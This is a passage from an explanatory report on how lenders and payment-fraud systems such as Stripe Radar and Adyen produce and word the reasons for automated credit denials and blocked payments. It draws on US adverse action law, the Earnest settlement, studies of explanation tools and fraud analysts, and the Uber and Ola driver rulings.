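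The researchers also applied the method to 9,443 real records of home-equity credit from the scoring company FICO. Late payments were the main reason for 39% of the applicants they classed as declined, and revolving debt for 32%. The true default risks are unknown and the researchers chose the cut-off themselves, so these results show only that the calculation works on real records. Nobody could compare the calculated reasons with those the lenders had given.

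### Why tests of faithfulness can disagree

A lender may want to test whether its computed reasons are faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established criteria for faithfulness can give opposite results. In the formulas below, the score measures the model's support for its decision, and the "named features" are the features listed in the explanation.

- Infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)². The prediction comes from the explanation's own numbers when someone alters the inputs. Lower is better.
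- Sufficiency = full score − score with only the named features kept. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness = full score − score with the named features deleted. Higher is better.

In one example, a model has four features and a full score of 20. Deleting features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. On their own, features 1 and 2 give a score of only 1, features 3 and 4 give 6, features 2 and 3 give 7, and features 1 and 4 give 5. Three explanations assign different numbers to the features, and each consists of the two features with the highest numbers.

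| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one criterion (in bold). The numbers 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the changes in score when single features are deleted, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone support very little of the score, so that explanation has the worst sufficiency. When features 3 and 4 are deleted, only features 1 and 2 remain and the score falls from 20 to 1, so the explanation that names 3 and 4 is best for comprehensiveness.

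These results are not measurement errors, because when features interact, the ones an explanation names can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a 100-point penalty requires both a short history and high card use. An explanation that names only card use gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness, because deleting card use removes the whole penalty, but the worst possible score for sufficiency, because card use alone triggers no penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a general demand for faithfulness does not determine what an explanation claims, and that the explanation's purpose must determine it. This is persuasive, but it gives a lender some freedom to pick a flattering test, so the lender should choose and justify the criterion before seeing the results.

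They apply this idea to a procedure for adverse action notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related fields into factors, calculates Shapley values against an approved reference profile and reports the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues examined the choice of reference and the treatment of interactions.

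They see good reasons to use a reference close to the approval threshold. A denial letter explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the commentary's methods uses applicants who narrowly passed. Such a reference also shows people where they fell short of qualifying. The bank's procedure permits this choice, but the published illustration used a more favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor. The argument rules out comparing applicants with an ideal borrower, but it does not settle the choice between the two sets of references in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. Both sets came from just inside the threshold, yet they gave different main reasons for almost a third of the declined applicants.

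How to treat interactions remains unresolved. Shapley values have the advantage of dividing a joint penalty between two factors instead of counting the same 100 points twice. But the commentary does not require lenders to say how much each factor contributed, so it does not make the largest share the test of a principal reason. The letters are also supposed to help people find errors and serious weaknesses in their records, and the example with late payments and inquiries shows how an even split can hide one. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement, because ranking factors by their individual effects fails whenever either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty.

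### Early tests on real applicants

The disagreements in these constructed examples raise the question of how well explanation tools perform on real credit records. In April 2022, FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, and researchers from Stanford's business school released the first results of a large comparison (FinRegLab, 2022). The figures here come from the July 2023 update by Blattner and colleagues.

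The team used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build simple models with 44 fields and complex ones with 652. Some participating technology companies contributed their own models. The researchers selected 3,000 credit-card applicants whose estimated default risk exceeded 10% and treated them as rejected. Five companies used their tools to pick four fields that drove each rejection, and the researchers did the same with free software.

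Most of the tools used SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Others used LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around one applicant's record and uses it to identify the important fields. The researchers also picked four fields at random for comparison.

Two tests checked the chosen fields. The first found other applicants with nearly the same values on all four fields and counted how many the model accepted. If the four fields explained the rejection, the model should have accepted few of these applicants. The second test changed the four fields in the applicant's favour and measured how much the estimated risk fell. The average results for the complex models were as follows:

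| How the tool picked four fields | Neighbours accepted | Change in estimated default risk | Rejected applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The best tools all picked the fields with the largest positive SHAP values, which had raised the estimated risk most. Some other tools used SHAP but ignored the sign, and between 15% and 24% of their neighbours were accepted. These tools probably did worse because they could pick fields with large negative values, which had helped the applicant and so make no sense as reasons for rejection. A lender could use respected software, calculate every value correctly and still give worse reasons by ignoring the sign when sorting the fields.

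The neighbour test is a version of local sufficiency, since it measures how often people who match the stated reasons get the same result. The test that changes the fields is closer to comprehensiveness. The two criteria can conflict, but here the same tools did better on both tests.

The best tools did look better on the first test than on the second. About 96% of the neighbours were also rejected, but changing the four fields would have got only 13% of applicants accepted. Blattner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to correlated fields. People who match on four fields tend to be similar on many related ones, but the second test changed only those four. In a model with hundreds of fields, changing four is seldom enough to reverse a decision. Many of the applicants also started far above the 10% threshold.

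The study could rank the tools against each other and against random choice, but it could not establish that any tool had found the true main reasons, because nobody knew what those were. The models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's own would. The data provider required the researchers to hide the descriptions of certain fields, which prevented the companies from translating their results into reason codes. The tests therefore produced lists of fields, not the reasons an applicant would read in a letter.

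## How stated reasons for credit denials go wrong

Someone has to put the list of fields into words for the denial letter. A lender can pick a sensible reference and calculate every Shapley value correctly but still send the wrong reason, because its software has no phrase for the factor that mattered or because an employee chose a phrase that was close but inexact.

### From a model's output to a phrase

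Suppose a man applies to refinance his student loans and the lender uses a model to deny his application. He scores 60 points below applicants who narrowly passed. The lender attributes 30 of those points to the default rate among former students of his college, 15 to his type of degree, 10 to his income and 5 to his card balances. Its list of reasons for denial includes income and card balances but not education. The reasons in his letter depend on how the lender handles the missing education factors.

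| How the lender fills the letter | What the applicant reads | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skips factors that have no phrase | "Income insufficient", "balances too high" | Both reasons are true, but they account for only 15 of the 60 points |
| Picks the nearest phrase for the college's default rate | "Income insufficient" | The phrase describes a different factor |
| Uses a broad category | "Applicant background" | He cannot tell which part of his background counted |
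| Adds the missing phrases | "Default rate at your college", "type of degree", "income insufficient", "balances too high" | Nothing, though he may well find the main reason unfair |

Skipping is the hardest of these errors to notice, because every phrase in the letter describes something that did lower the score. The man could check his income and balances, find that both phrases are accurate, and spend a year paying down his cards. Even if he made up the whole shortfall on both factors, he would still be 45 points below the people who narrowly passed.

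Broad phrases can be just as unhelpful. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), since withdrawn, gave the example of an algorithm that refuses someone credit because of their profession. Citing "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet the legal standard, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of what it pays. In the circular's other example, a lender cuts a customer's card limit because of where the customer shops, and gives "purchasing history" as the reason. The lender would probably need to specify the type of shop, its location or the goods bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

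Some grouping of fields is unavoidable. The complex models that Blattner and colleagues tested had 652 fields, so each phrase on a menu of 30 would have to cover about 22 fields. This does little harm when the fields measure nearly the same thing, but more when two people who get the same phrase would have to correct different things. Appendix C of Regulation B, in a copy that the website CustomsMobile checked for updates in August 2026, gives the example of lenders that count references from banks but ignore those from finance companies. Their letters should cite "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant who read the broader phrase might send more references from finance companies, which the lender would also ignore.

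A menu of single factors is also poorly suited to describing interactions, such as when a model penalizes the combination of a short credit history and high card use. Listing the two separately would suggest that each counted against the applicant by itself. The lender could add one phrase for the pair, but it would first have to know that the model penalizes them jointly.

### The duty to give reasons

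In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for credit denials. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Anyone it refuses has a right to a statement of reasons, which is valid "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action also includes revoking credit and changing the terms of an existing arrangement, with some exceptions. The lender may leave the reasons out of its first letter and tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days, so an applicant who doesn't ask may never learn them.

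Regulation B, which implements the act, also requires the reasons to indicate the principal grounds for the decision. Its Appendix C, which contains the sample forms, states that a lender does not meet its duty by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". If the form omits reasons that a lender commonly uses, the lender should add them or substitute them for others on the form.

Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for a denial. The letter that left out the man's college and degree would therefore break this standard, although both of its phrases were true.

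The commentary also puts accuracy before plausibility. A lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. A more intuitive reason would make the letter more convincing but less accurate. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, however, so a letter can meet the legal standard and still leave her unsure what to change.

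Lenders can also take their reasons from the wrong score. Many buy a credit score from an outside company and use it alongside other information. If a lender uses such a score in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the purchased score, and according to the CFPB commentary, listing them does not satisfy the lender's duty to explain its own decision. For example, recent inquiries might have lowered an applicant's purchased score, while the lender refused her mainly because its model counted a recent job change against her.

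Lenders can also misuse the reason "credit application incomplete." They may give this reason if the application lacked the information they needed to decide. If a lender had enough information and denied the application after evaluating it, the commentary requires the lender to state the actual reasons, even if parts of the application were blank.

### The Earnest settlement

On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced its settlement with the student-loan company Earnest Operations in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Earnest denied the allegations, and because of the settlement, no court ruled on them.

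According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest applied the green-card rule in the first of its three underwriting stages, before applicants had submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. For applicants who passed the knockout rules, Earnest's models produced a score used to recommend approval or refusal and, for approved loans, an interest rate.

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendation, but the state alleges that until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price, and that Earnest had no practice for recording these exceptions. A refusal could therefore come from a knockout rule, a model or an underwriter, and an accurate letter would need different reasons in each case. Without a record of the override, it would be difficult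 to work out later which reasons were right.

When employees denied an application manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The developers had written the list into the company's database, so employees could not add to it. The models for refinancing and new student loans used educational variables, including the school's rank, the type of degree and the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often a school's borrowers default. The state alleges that the menu lacked numerous reasons at one time or another, including some of these variables, and that employees then substituted another reason from the menu.

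Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons automatically. This model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to determine why the underwriting model had refused the application "without insight as to why the model declined the application". The employee could look for weaknesses in the applicant's file, but the underwriting model had not necessarily penalised those weaknesses. An employee in this position is likely to give plausible reasons that match the actual basis for the refusal only by chance.

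The state alleges that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate in its refinancing model, which ended in September 2017, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised. If an applicant's letter cited income when her college's default rate had made the difference, she would have had no reason to ask whether the lender should be judging her by her college. The settlement contains no allegation that Earnest left variables off the menu of reasons to prevent such questions.

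None of this required a complex model. The refinancing model at issue began as the hand-built scorecard, and anyone with access to the scorecard and the menu could have compared them and found the missing phrases. According to the state, Earnest designed its later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate decisions from the refinancing business. That model may have been harder to inspect, and it could have carried over the old choices.

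The settlement is good evidence of how a reason can change between the decision and the letter. It contains one side's allegations about one company and does not give the number of wrong letters, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Its remedies are more useful to other lenders, because they amount to a list of what someone would need in order to trace a letter back to a decision. Earnest must keep:

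- for each application, the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, the outcome and any price offered
- for each underwriting model, the training algorithm, the training and test data, the parameters, the dates of use and the results of fair-lending tests
- for each knockout rule, the features it considers, their thresholds, the dates of use and the test results
- documentation of both algorithmic and human underwriting decisions, for at least four years

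Earnest must also have methods for validating the accuracy of each reason on every notice. With these records, an examiner could take a letter from two years earlier, find the rules then in force, run the same model on the same inputs and see whether the stated reasons fit. The required inventories do not mention past versions of the drop-down menu, a surprising omission given the allegations, although Earnest could hardly validate its old letters without them. The settlement also calls for "interpretable models" without defining the term. An interpretable model would help employees find the reason for a denial, but they would still need wording that describes it.

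### The case for standard phrases

Lenders have good arguments for using a fixed list. It keeps letters short, and few applicants would read an account of how several hundred fields affected their score. It also keeps letters consistent. If employees wrote reasons freely, two people refused on the same grounds might get quite different letters, and the lender would struggle to count how often it gave each reason to men and to women. The sample forms also offer some legal reassurance, because a lender that uses their phrases meets its duty as long as those phrases are specific and state the principal reasons.

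The Earnest allegations lend some support to the argument for consistency. The company's written policy reportedly included a five-page appendix of factors for underwriters to consider, but no guidance on how to balance them. The state alleges that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes. Giving the same underwriters a blank box for their reasons might have added a second source of variation.

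These arguments justify short, uniform letters but not an incomplete menu of reasons. The commentary's advice to give no more than four reasons applies to each letter, so a lender could keep 200 phrases in its database and print only four of them. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. A lender that cites income whenever the real factor is the applicant's college will be consistent but wrong every time. Its statistics would then make it look as though its customers had a problem with income.

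Keeping the menu accurate takes work, because whenever developers add a variable to the model, someone has to check that a suitable phrase exists and write one if it doesn't. But the basic check is simple. Before using the model to refuse anyone, the lender lists every variable that can lower a score, puts the matching phrase beside it and looks for blanks. It can then look for phrases that cover too many different variables. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) recommends that lenders validate explanation techniques in the contexts where they use them. For a denial letter, lenders should validate the wording as well as the calculation.

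The law requires lenders to name the factor behind a credit denial. Some lenders might object that a precise reason reveals too much about their model. That objection has some force against publishing weights or thresholds, which the law does not require.

### What remains in force in December 2026

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). They included two circulars on denial letters, both of which are still on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The older one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), addressed lenders whose models were too opaque to explain. It concluded that failing to understand their own methods was no defence, and that the law did not let lenders use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders that approximated a model's reasoning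 after the fact had to be able to validate the approximation. The 2023 circular dealt with sample forms and vague phrases.

Neither circular created the duty to give specific reasons, and the 2023 circular stated that such documents impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Its best-known point, that ticking the closest item on the form is not enough, came from Appendix C of Regulation B, which still applies, as do the statute and the commentary. Lenders and applicants lost the bureau's explicit application of those texts to complex algorithms, along with its examples about professions and shopping. The conclusion about opaque models still seems right, because the statute requires specific reasons and makes no exception for lenders that cannot work them out. But a lender that disputes it no longer has to argue against the bureau's published position.

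Enforcement may have changed more than the law. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives the burden of compliance as one reason for the withdrawal, which it describes as "not necessarily final", and announces that the bureau is reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. The OCC, which supervises national banks, has also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models. States can still act. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest two months after the CFPB's withdrawal, and the state's allegations about inaccurate letters rely on the act, Regulation B and state consumer law, without citing either circular. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

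The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, in a rule published in April 2026 that took effect on July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, identifies three changes. The regulation no longer recognises claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. It also defines more narrowly what counts as discouraging people from applying, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lend to disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* strongly criticises the rule but lists adverse action notices and record retention among the parts of the regulation that the rule left unchanged. It also describes a lawsuit seeking to overturn the rule.

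Under the amendments, a claim in a case like Earnest's that the Cohort Default Rate had a disparate impact would face a federal regulation that rejects disparate-impact claims, although state law might still allow it. The amendments would not weaken a claim that the letters gave the wrong reasons.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. When an automated system materially influences a refusal of credit, the lender must give the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. A federal notice will satisfy this requirement only if it also contains the information the state law requires. Federal letters leave out the system's role. A reason such as "Balances too high" does not tell an applicant whether a rule or a model led to the refusal, so many lenders may have to add to their letters.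 How much they add will depend partly on the state's implementing rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law has now adopted these rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

Consumers in Colorado will also be able to ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output and must not simply defer to it. An employee with no insight into why the model refused an application, as Massachusetts alleged of some staff at Earnest, would not meet that standard. The act does not apply these duties to fraud-prevention technology.

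## Fraud systems whose rules test a learned risk score

Payment-fraud systems work much faster than lenders and give the people they refuse far less information. Stripe's fraud tool, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to *How we built it*, an article by a Stripe engineer. Merchants see a list of rules and a record of each payment's outcome. The most important rule has long been one that tests the model's output.

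### One blocked payment, step by step

Suppose someone tries to buy a $400 camera from an online shop that still uses Radar's original default rules.

1. The model gives the payment a risk score of 92.
2. Radar converts the score into a risk level, which is "highest" because 92 is above the default cut-off of 75.
3. Radar checks the payment against the shop's rules, one of which blocks any payment whose risk level is "highest".
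4. Radar blocks the payment and records the reason as "highest_risk_level", with the message "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky."

The record is true, since the rule exists, Radar applied it, and a score of 74 would not have triggered it. But the recorded reason explains almost nothing about why the model gave this payment a high score. A thief who had tried thirty stolen cards that morning and an honest customer sending a gift to a hotel abroad could both score 92, and their records would give the same reason. As with the lender's 9% threshold, the model has already assessed the risk before the rule runs.

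The record helps a merchant tell blocks made by the default rule from those made by the merchant's own custom rules. According to Stripe's programming reference page *Class Charge.Outcome*, a payment blocked by a custom rule gets a different reason, "rule", so the merchant can count the blocks from each source. But a custom rule can itself test a risk score, so the model may still have contributed to a block with that reason.

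### Cut-offs that move

Stripe is phasing out the default blocking rule. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, merchants on certain plans now choose a setting instead, such as "Maximize protection" or "Maximize revenue". The setting determines the blocking thresholds for several models, including one that estimates the chance that a payment will lead to a fraud dispute and another that estimates the chance of an early fraud warning. Once a merchant selects a setting, Radar switches off the old rule and the merchant cannot turn it back on. Merchants can still write their own rules using the old score.

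Replacing the rule removes a readable condition from the merchant's list, but that condition explained little. The merchant may lose more in predictability. Under a fixed cut-off of 75, a payment that scores 70 gets through on any day. Stripe also offers dynamic risk thresholds, which temporarily block more elevated-risk and high-risk card payments when Radar detects that a merchant is under attack. A payment that scores 70 might then succeed on Monday, fail during an attack on Tuesday and succeed again on Thursday. A faithful explanation of Tuesday's refusal would have to mention the attack, because the payment itself had not changed.

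The labels can also mislead a merchant who tries to match a payment to a rule. The "overall risk level" on Stripe's payment page reflects the highest of the scores that contributed to the decision, but the risk level that rules test reflects only the older risk score. A payment with a very high dispute score but an older score of 58 can therefore appear as "Highest" on the page without triggering a rule that blocks "highest" payments.

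Stripe modifies the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform and to collect data for future ones. When a system blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it, so a system that always blocked high scores would produce little data on its false alarms. A merchant who treats every recorded score as the model's estimate will be wrong about the modified payments.

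Even an accurate score does not determine whether a payment is too risky to accept, because this depends on the merchant's costs. Adyen's *Machine learning rules*, a guide from another payment company, recommends a lower blocking threshold for retailers with thin margins and high fraud costs, and a higher one for most sellers of digital goods. If p is the probability of fraud, F the cost of letting a fraudulent payment through and D the cost of turning away a genuine customer, blocking is cheaper when:

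p × F > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (D + F)

If fraud costs an electronics shop $90 and turning away a genuine customer costs it $10, the shop should block payments with more than a 10% chance of fraud. For a games site that loses $10 to fraud and $40 when it turns away a genuine customer, the cut-off is 80%. The shop would block a card payment with a 30% chance of fraud and the games site would accept it, because their costs differ.

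### The wrong security code

Radar's rule about card security codes looks more like an ordinary readable rule. The card issuer checks the security code, or CVC, the three- or four-digit number printed on a card, but may approve a payment even when the code is wrong, so Radar lets merchants block such payments. The older version of the rule blocks every payment that fails the check. Since December 17, 2024, new merchants have seen a version that blocks such a payment "unless Stripe evaluates it as low risk".

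Suppose a merchant receives 20,000 payments in a month and 1,000 of them fail the check. The model rates 850 of the failed payments as low risk.

| Payments | Number | Blocked by the older rule | Blocked by the newer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 19,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong code, rated low risk | 850 | 850 | 0 |
| Wrong code, not rated low risk | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Under the older rule, the wrong code fully explains each of the 1,000 blocks. Under the newer rule, it is necessary for all 150 blocks, because those payments would have gone through with a correct code. But only 15% of the payments that failed the check were blocked, so "wrong security code" has a local sufficiency of 15%. The model alone determined which 150 of the 1,000 payments were blocked, even though this rule allows it only to spare payments and never to block one that passed the check.

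The more useful reason depends on who is asking. A customer who mistyped the code needs to know about the mistake, because retyping the code correctly would get the payment past this rule. A merchant who wants to know whether the rule treats customers fairly needs to know about the score. For example, if 200 of the 1,000 failed payments came from foreign cards, the rule might block 90 of those and only 60 of the 800 domestic ones. It would then block 45% of the foreign payments and 7.5% of the domestic ones, although every blocked customer had entered a wrong code and this could truthfully be recorded as the reason each time.

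Stripe discloses the model's role to merchants in its dashboard, which calls the newer rule "if CVC verification fails based on risk score". The description omits the model only if someone shortens it to "wrong security code".

### Ordinary rules with a score inside

Stripe encourages merchants to add the model's output to their own rules. One of its examples starts with a rule that blocks all cards issued outside the US, which would refuse many legitimate payments. The improved version blocks a foreign card only if the risk level is also "elevated". The model's output now determines which foreign cards are blocked, though a merchant might still describe this as the rule against foreign cards.

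Merchants can also apply a custom rule to only a share of the payments that match it. At a setting of 5%, Radar blocks 5% of matching payments and ignores the rule for the rest, which lets the merchant watch the effects before extending the rule. The rule's condition then has a local sufficiency of 5%, unless other rules block some of the remaining payments. The blocked payments fell into the share of traffic that the merchant chose for the trial, and neither the condition nor the risk score distinguishes them from the others.

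When a payment breaks several rules, the order in which Radar checks them can change which rule blocks it, and therefore what is recorded, but not whether Radar blocks it. According to Stripe's *Rules reference*, allow rules come before block rules, and rules that need the issuer's answer run after those that don't. If a merchant blocks all payments over $1,000 and also uses the older security-code rule, a $1,500 payment with a wrong code would fail because of its amount. If the merchant removed the limit, the payment would still fail because of the code.

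The model also affects how merchants judge rules that do not mention it. Radar's dashboard estimates how much fraud each block rule has prevented and how many legitimate payments it has stopped. These estimates rely on the model's risk scores, because merchants cannot observe whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be fraudulent. A merchant who wrote a rule to catch fraud that the model tends to miss might therefore see a low estimate of fraud prevented and delete a useful rule.

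### What the merchant, the analyst and the shopper learn

People connected with the same blocked payment receive very different accounts of it.

| Person | What Stripe makes available or recommends |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The reason code, the risk level and, on some plans, the score |
| Merchant's fraud analyst | The same record, plus risk factors, related payments and locations |
| Shopper | A generic decline and advice to contact the card issuer |

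Stripe's *Risk insights* describes a display that gives the analyst additional information. The display can show whether the cardholder's name matches the email address and how often payments linked to that email address have succeeded across Stripe's network. It also shows other payments to the merchant from the same card, customer or internet address. An analyst who sees twenty cards used from one internet address has good reason to suspect that someone is testing stolen card numbers.

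But a list of factors does not show how much each one affected the score. Stripe's engineer notes that many cards at one address can have an innocent explanation, and that the model uses this factor together with all the others. According to the article, which describes work under way in 2023, scores became harder to explain as Stripe moved to neural networks. At the time, Stripe's engineers had an internal table of the exact features that had raised or lowered a score the most, and were planning to share this information with merchants.

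Adyen announced a comparable feature for its merchants in *Smarter fraud decisions, made visible* (2025). Its blocking rule is named "Machine learning: fraud risk", and a merchant can open a payment to see the most influential signals, which may include the time the shopper spent entering the card number. Arrows show how strongly each signal counted, and the display also shows whether it pointed towards fraud. The breakdown is often ready within 15 minutes but can take up to two hours. The breakdown is closer to an explanation of the score than a plain list of factors, but three arrows are a coarse measure, and Adyen does not specify what the payment is compared with.

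In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, a 2026 announcement, Bakouch, one of Stripe's heads of product, says that businesses that host other sellers will also get AI-powered insights explaining why Radar has flagged a seller's account. He reports that new custom models detect at least 15% more fraud for early adopters, but gives no figure for how accurately the insights reflect the reasons for a flag.

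Shoppers get the least information, and some of it is misleading. When Stripe suspects fraud, it tells merchants to present the refusal as a generic decline and not to give the customer details. Customers with a generic decline are advised to contact their card issuer. But when Radar blocks a payment as too risky, Stripe does not obtain the issuer's authorization, according to Stripe's *Declines*, so the issuer may have no decision to explain. When Radar blocks a payment because of the security code, the issuer may already have approved it.

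The merchant can often help more than the bank can. A merchant who recognises a blocked customer can add the customer's email address or payment method to an allow list, which prevents Radar from blocking the next attempt. A customer who is sent to the bank is less likely to get this help.

### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

Explanations that a merchant's fraud analysts find interesting may not improve their decisions. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real payments from an online merchant. The analysts saw only the payment data in one version of the task, and the data and the model's score in another. In the remaining versions, they also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (which traces a score through the branches of decision trees). Each version without explanations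 used 200 payments, and each version with them used 300.

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. A company that compared explanations only with the bare score would have concluded that they worked, and missed that the analysts were more accurate without the model.

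Unlike in the analysts' normal work, half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent and every mistake counted equally. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, with the same analysts but different payments. The fraud rate was 15%, the same as in the payments the merchant's staff actually reviewed, and the analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague.

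Like some lenders' scorecards, the merchant's system had a grey band. It scored each payment from 0 to 1000, automatically approving those below 500 and rejecting those above 617. The experiment used payments in between, where the model was least certain. Of the experiment's seven versions, each with 500 payments, five matched those in the earlier study and two showed random or irrelevant explanations. These two controls are useful because any explanation, whatever its content, might make analysts slow down or feel more confident.

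Amarasinghe and colleagues measured mistakes in money, using what they call percent dollar regret:

revenue lost through mistakes / revenue possible with perfect decisions

Blocking a legitimate payment of value v costs (β + δλ) × v. Here β is the probability of losing the sale, λ is the customer's expected future value as a multiple of this payment, and δ is the probability of losing that future value. Approving a fraudulent payment costs α × v, where α includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. The possible revenue is the sum of (1 + λ) × v over all legitimate payments.

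A fictitious example shows how this differs from accuracy. Suppose α is 1.5 and λ is 3, and two analysts each review the same ten payments. Eight are legitimate and worth $2,000 in total, so the possible revenue is 4 × $2,000 = $8,000. The other two are fraudulent, one for $20 and one for $1,000. Each analyst makes one mistake, so both are 90% accurate. The first misses the $20 fraud, which costs $30, or about 0.4% of possible revenue. The second misses the $1,000 fraud, which costs $1,500, or about 19%.

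With the realistic fraud rate and this measure, the researchers found no evidence that any of the three explanation tools helped. The result weakens the case for buying such tools to improve reviews, but it comes from three analysts at one merchant and concerns only borderline payments. The explanations might have other uses, such as helping a merchant find a badly written rule or answer a complaint. Even a faithful explanation might not improve decisions if an experienced analyst had already noticed everything in it.

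### The case for withholding reasons

Fraudsters can use the reasons for a declined payment to improve their next attempt. A thief told that too many cards had come from one internet address would switch addresses, and one told that the email account was too new could look for an older one. Lenders face a weaker version of this problem because most applicants are asking for credit in their own name and cannot submit many altered applications in an hour.

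Privacy is another argument against detailed decline messages. The person at the checkout may not be the cardholder, and a detailed message could reveal that the owner has reported the card stolen. According to Stripe's *Card declines*, issuers discuss the specifics of a decline only with their cardholders, for privacy and security reasons. That restriction is sensible, but it still allows a genuine cardholder to get an answer after proving who they are.

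Fraudsters can learn what a system blocks even if it gives no reasons for refusing a payment. Someone with hundreds of stolen cards can change one detail at a time and see which payments succeed. Withholding reasons is worthwhile because it makes this slower and more expensive, but the thief can spread the expense over many attempts, while an honest customer has only one refused order to learn from.

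Honest customers may make up a large share of the people whose payments are blocked. Stripe's engineer puts fraud on the order of 1 in 1,000 payments and reports that Radar incorrectly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. In a million payments, these figures imply about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments blocked by mistake, so even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would fall on legitimate payments. The true share could be quite different because the fraud rate is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the calculation shows why a very low error rate can still affect many innocent people when fraud is rare.

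The need for secrecy depends on why the payment was blocked and who is being told. A customer can learn that an address was mistyped without learning how the model scores addresses. An auditor bound by confidentiality can examine factors that would be dangerous to publish. A reason can also be withheld without giving a misleading one. "Your bank declined this card" is false if the bank never received the request, but if the message said the bank had not refused the card, a thief might learn that it still worked. "We couldn't complete this payment, please contact us" avoids both problems and directs a genuine customer to someone who can lift the block.

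### Drivers accused of fraud

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had accused drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which cut off their work through the app. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. Uber argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that this involvement was much more than symbolic, and that the drivers concerned were entitled to an explanation.

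In the Ola case, the drivers sought information about several automated processes, including a fraud probability score. The court again sided largely with the drivers on access to information. The companies argued that they needed to protect trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold a meaningful explanation.

The finding about Uber's staff matters for any fraud system that sends flagged cases to a human reviewer. If a reviewer confirms every flag without examining the evidence, the model still determines the result, even though the record contains an employee's name. A company could check for this by counting how often reviewers overturn flags and by including cases it knows to be innocent without telling the reviewers. A low reversal rate alone would not prove that reviewers are ignoring the evidence, because they would also have few flags to overturn if the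 model were accurate.

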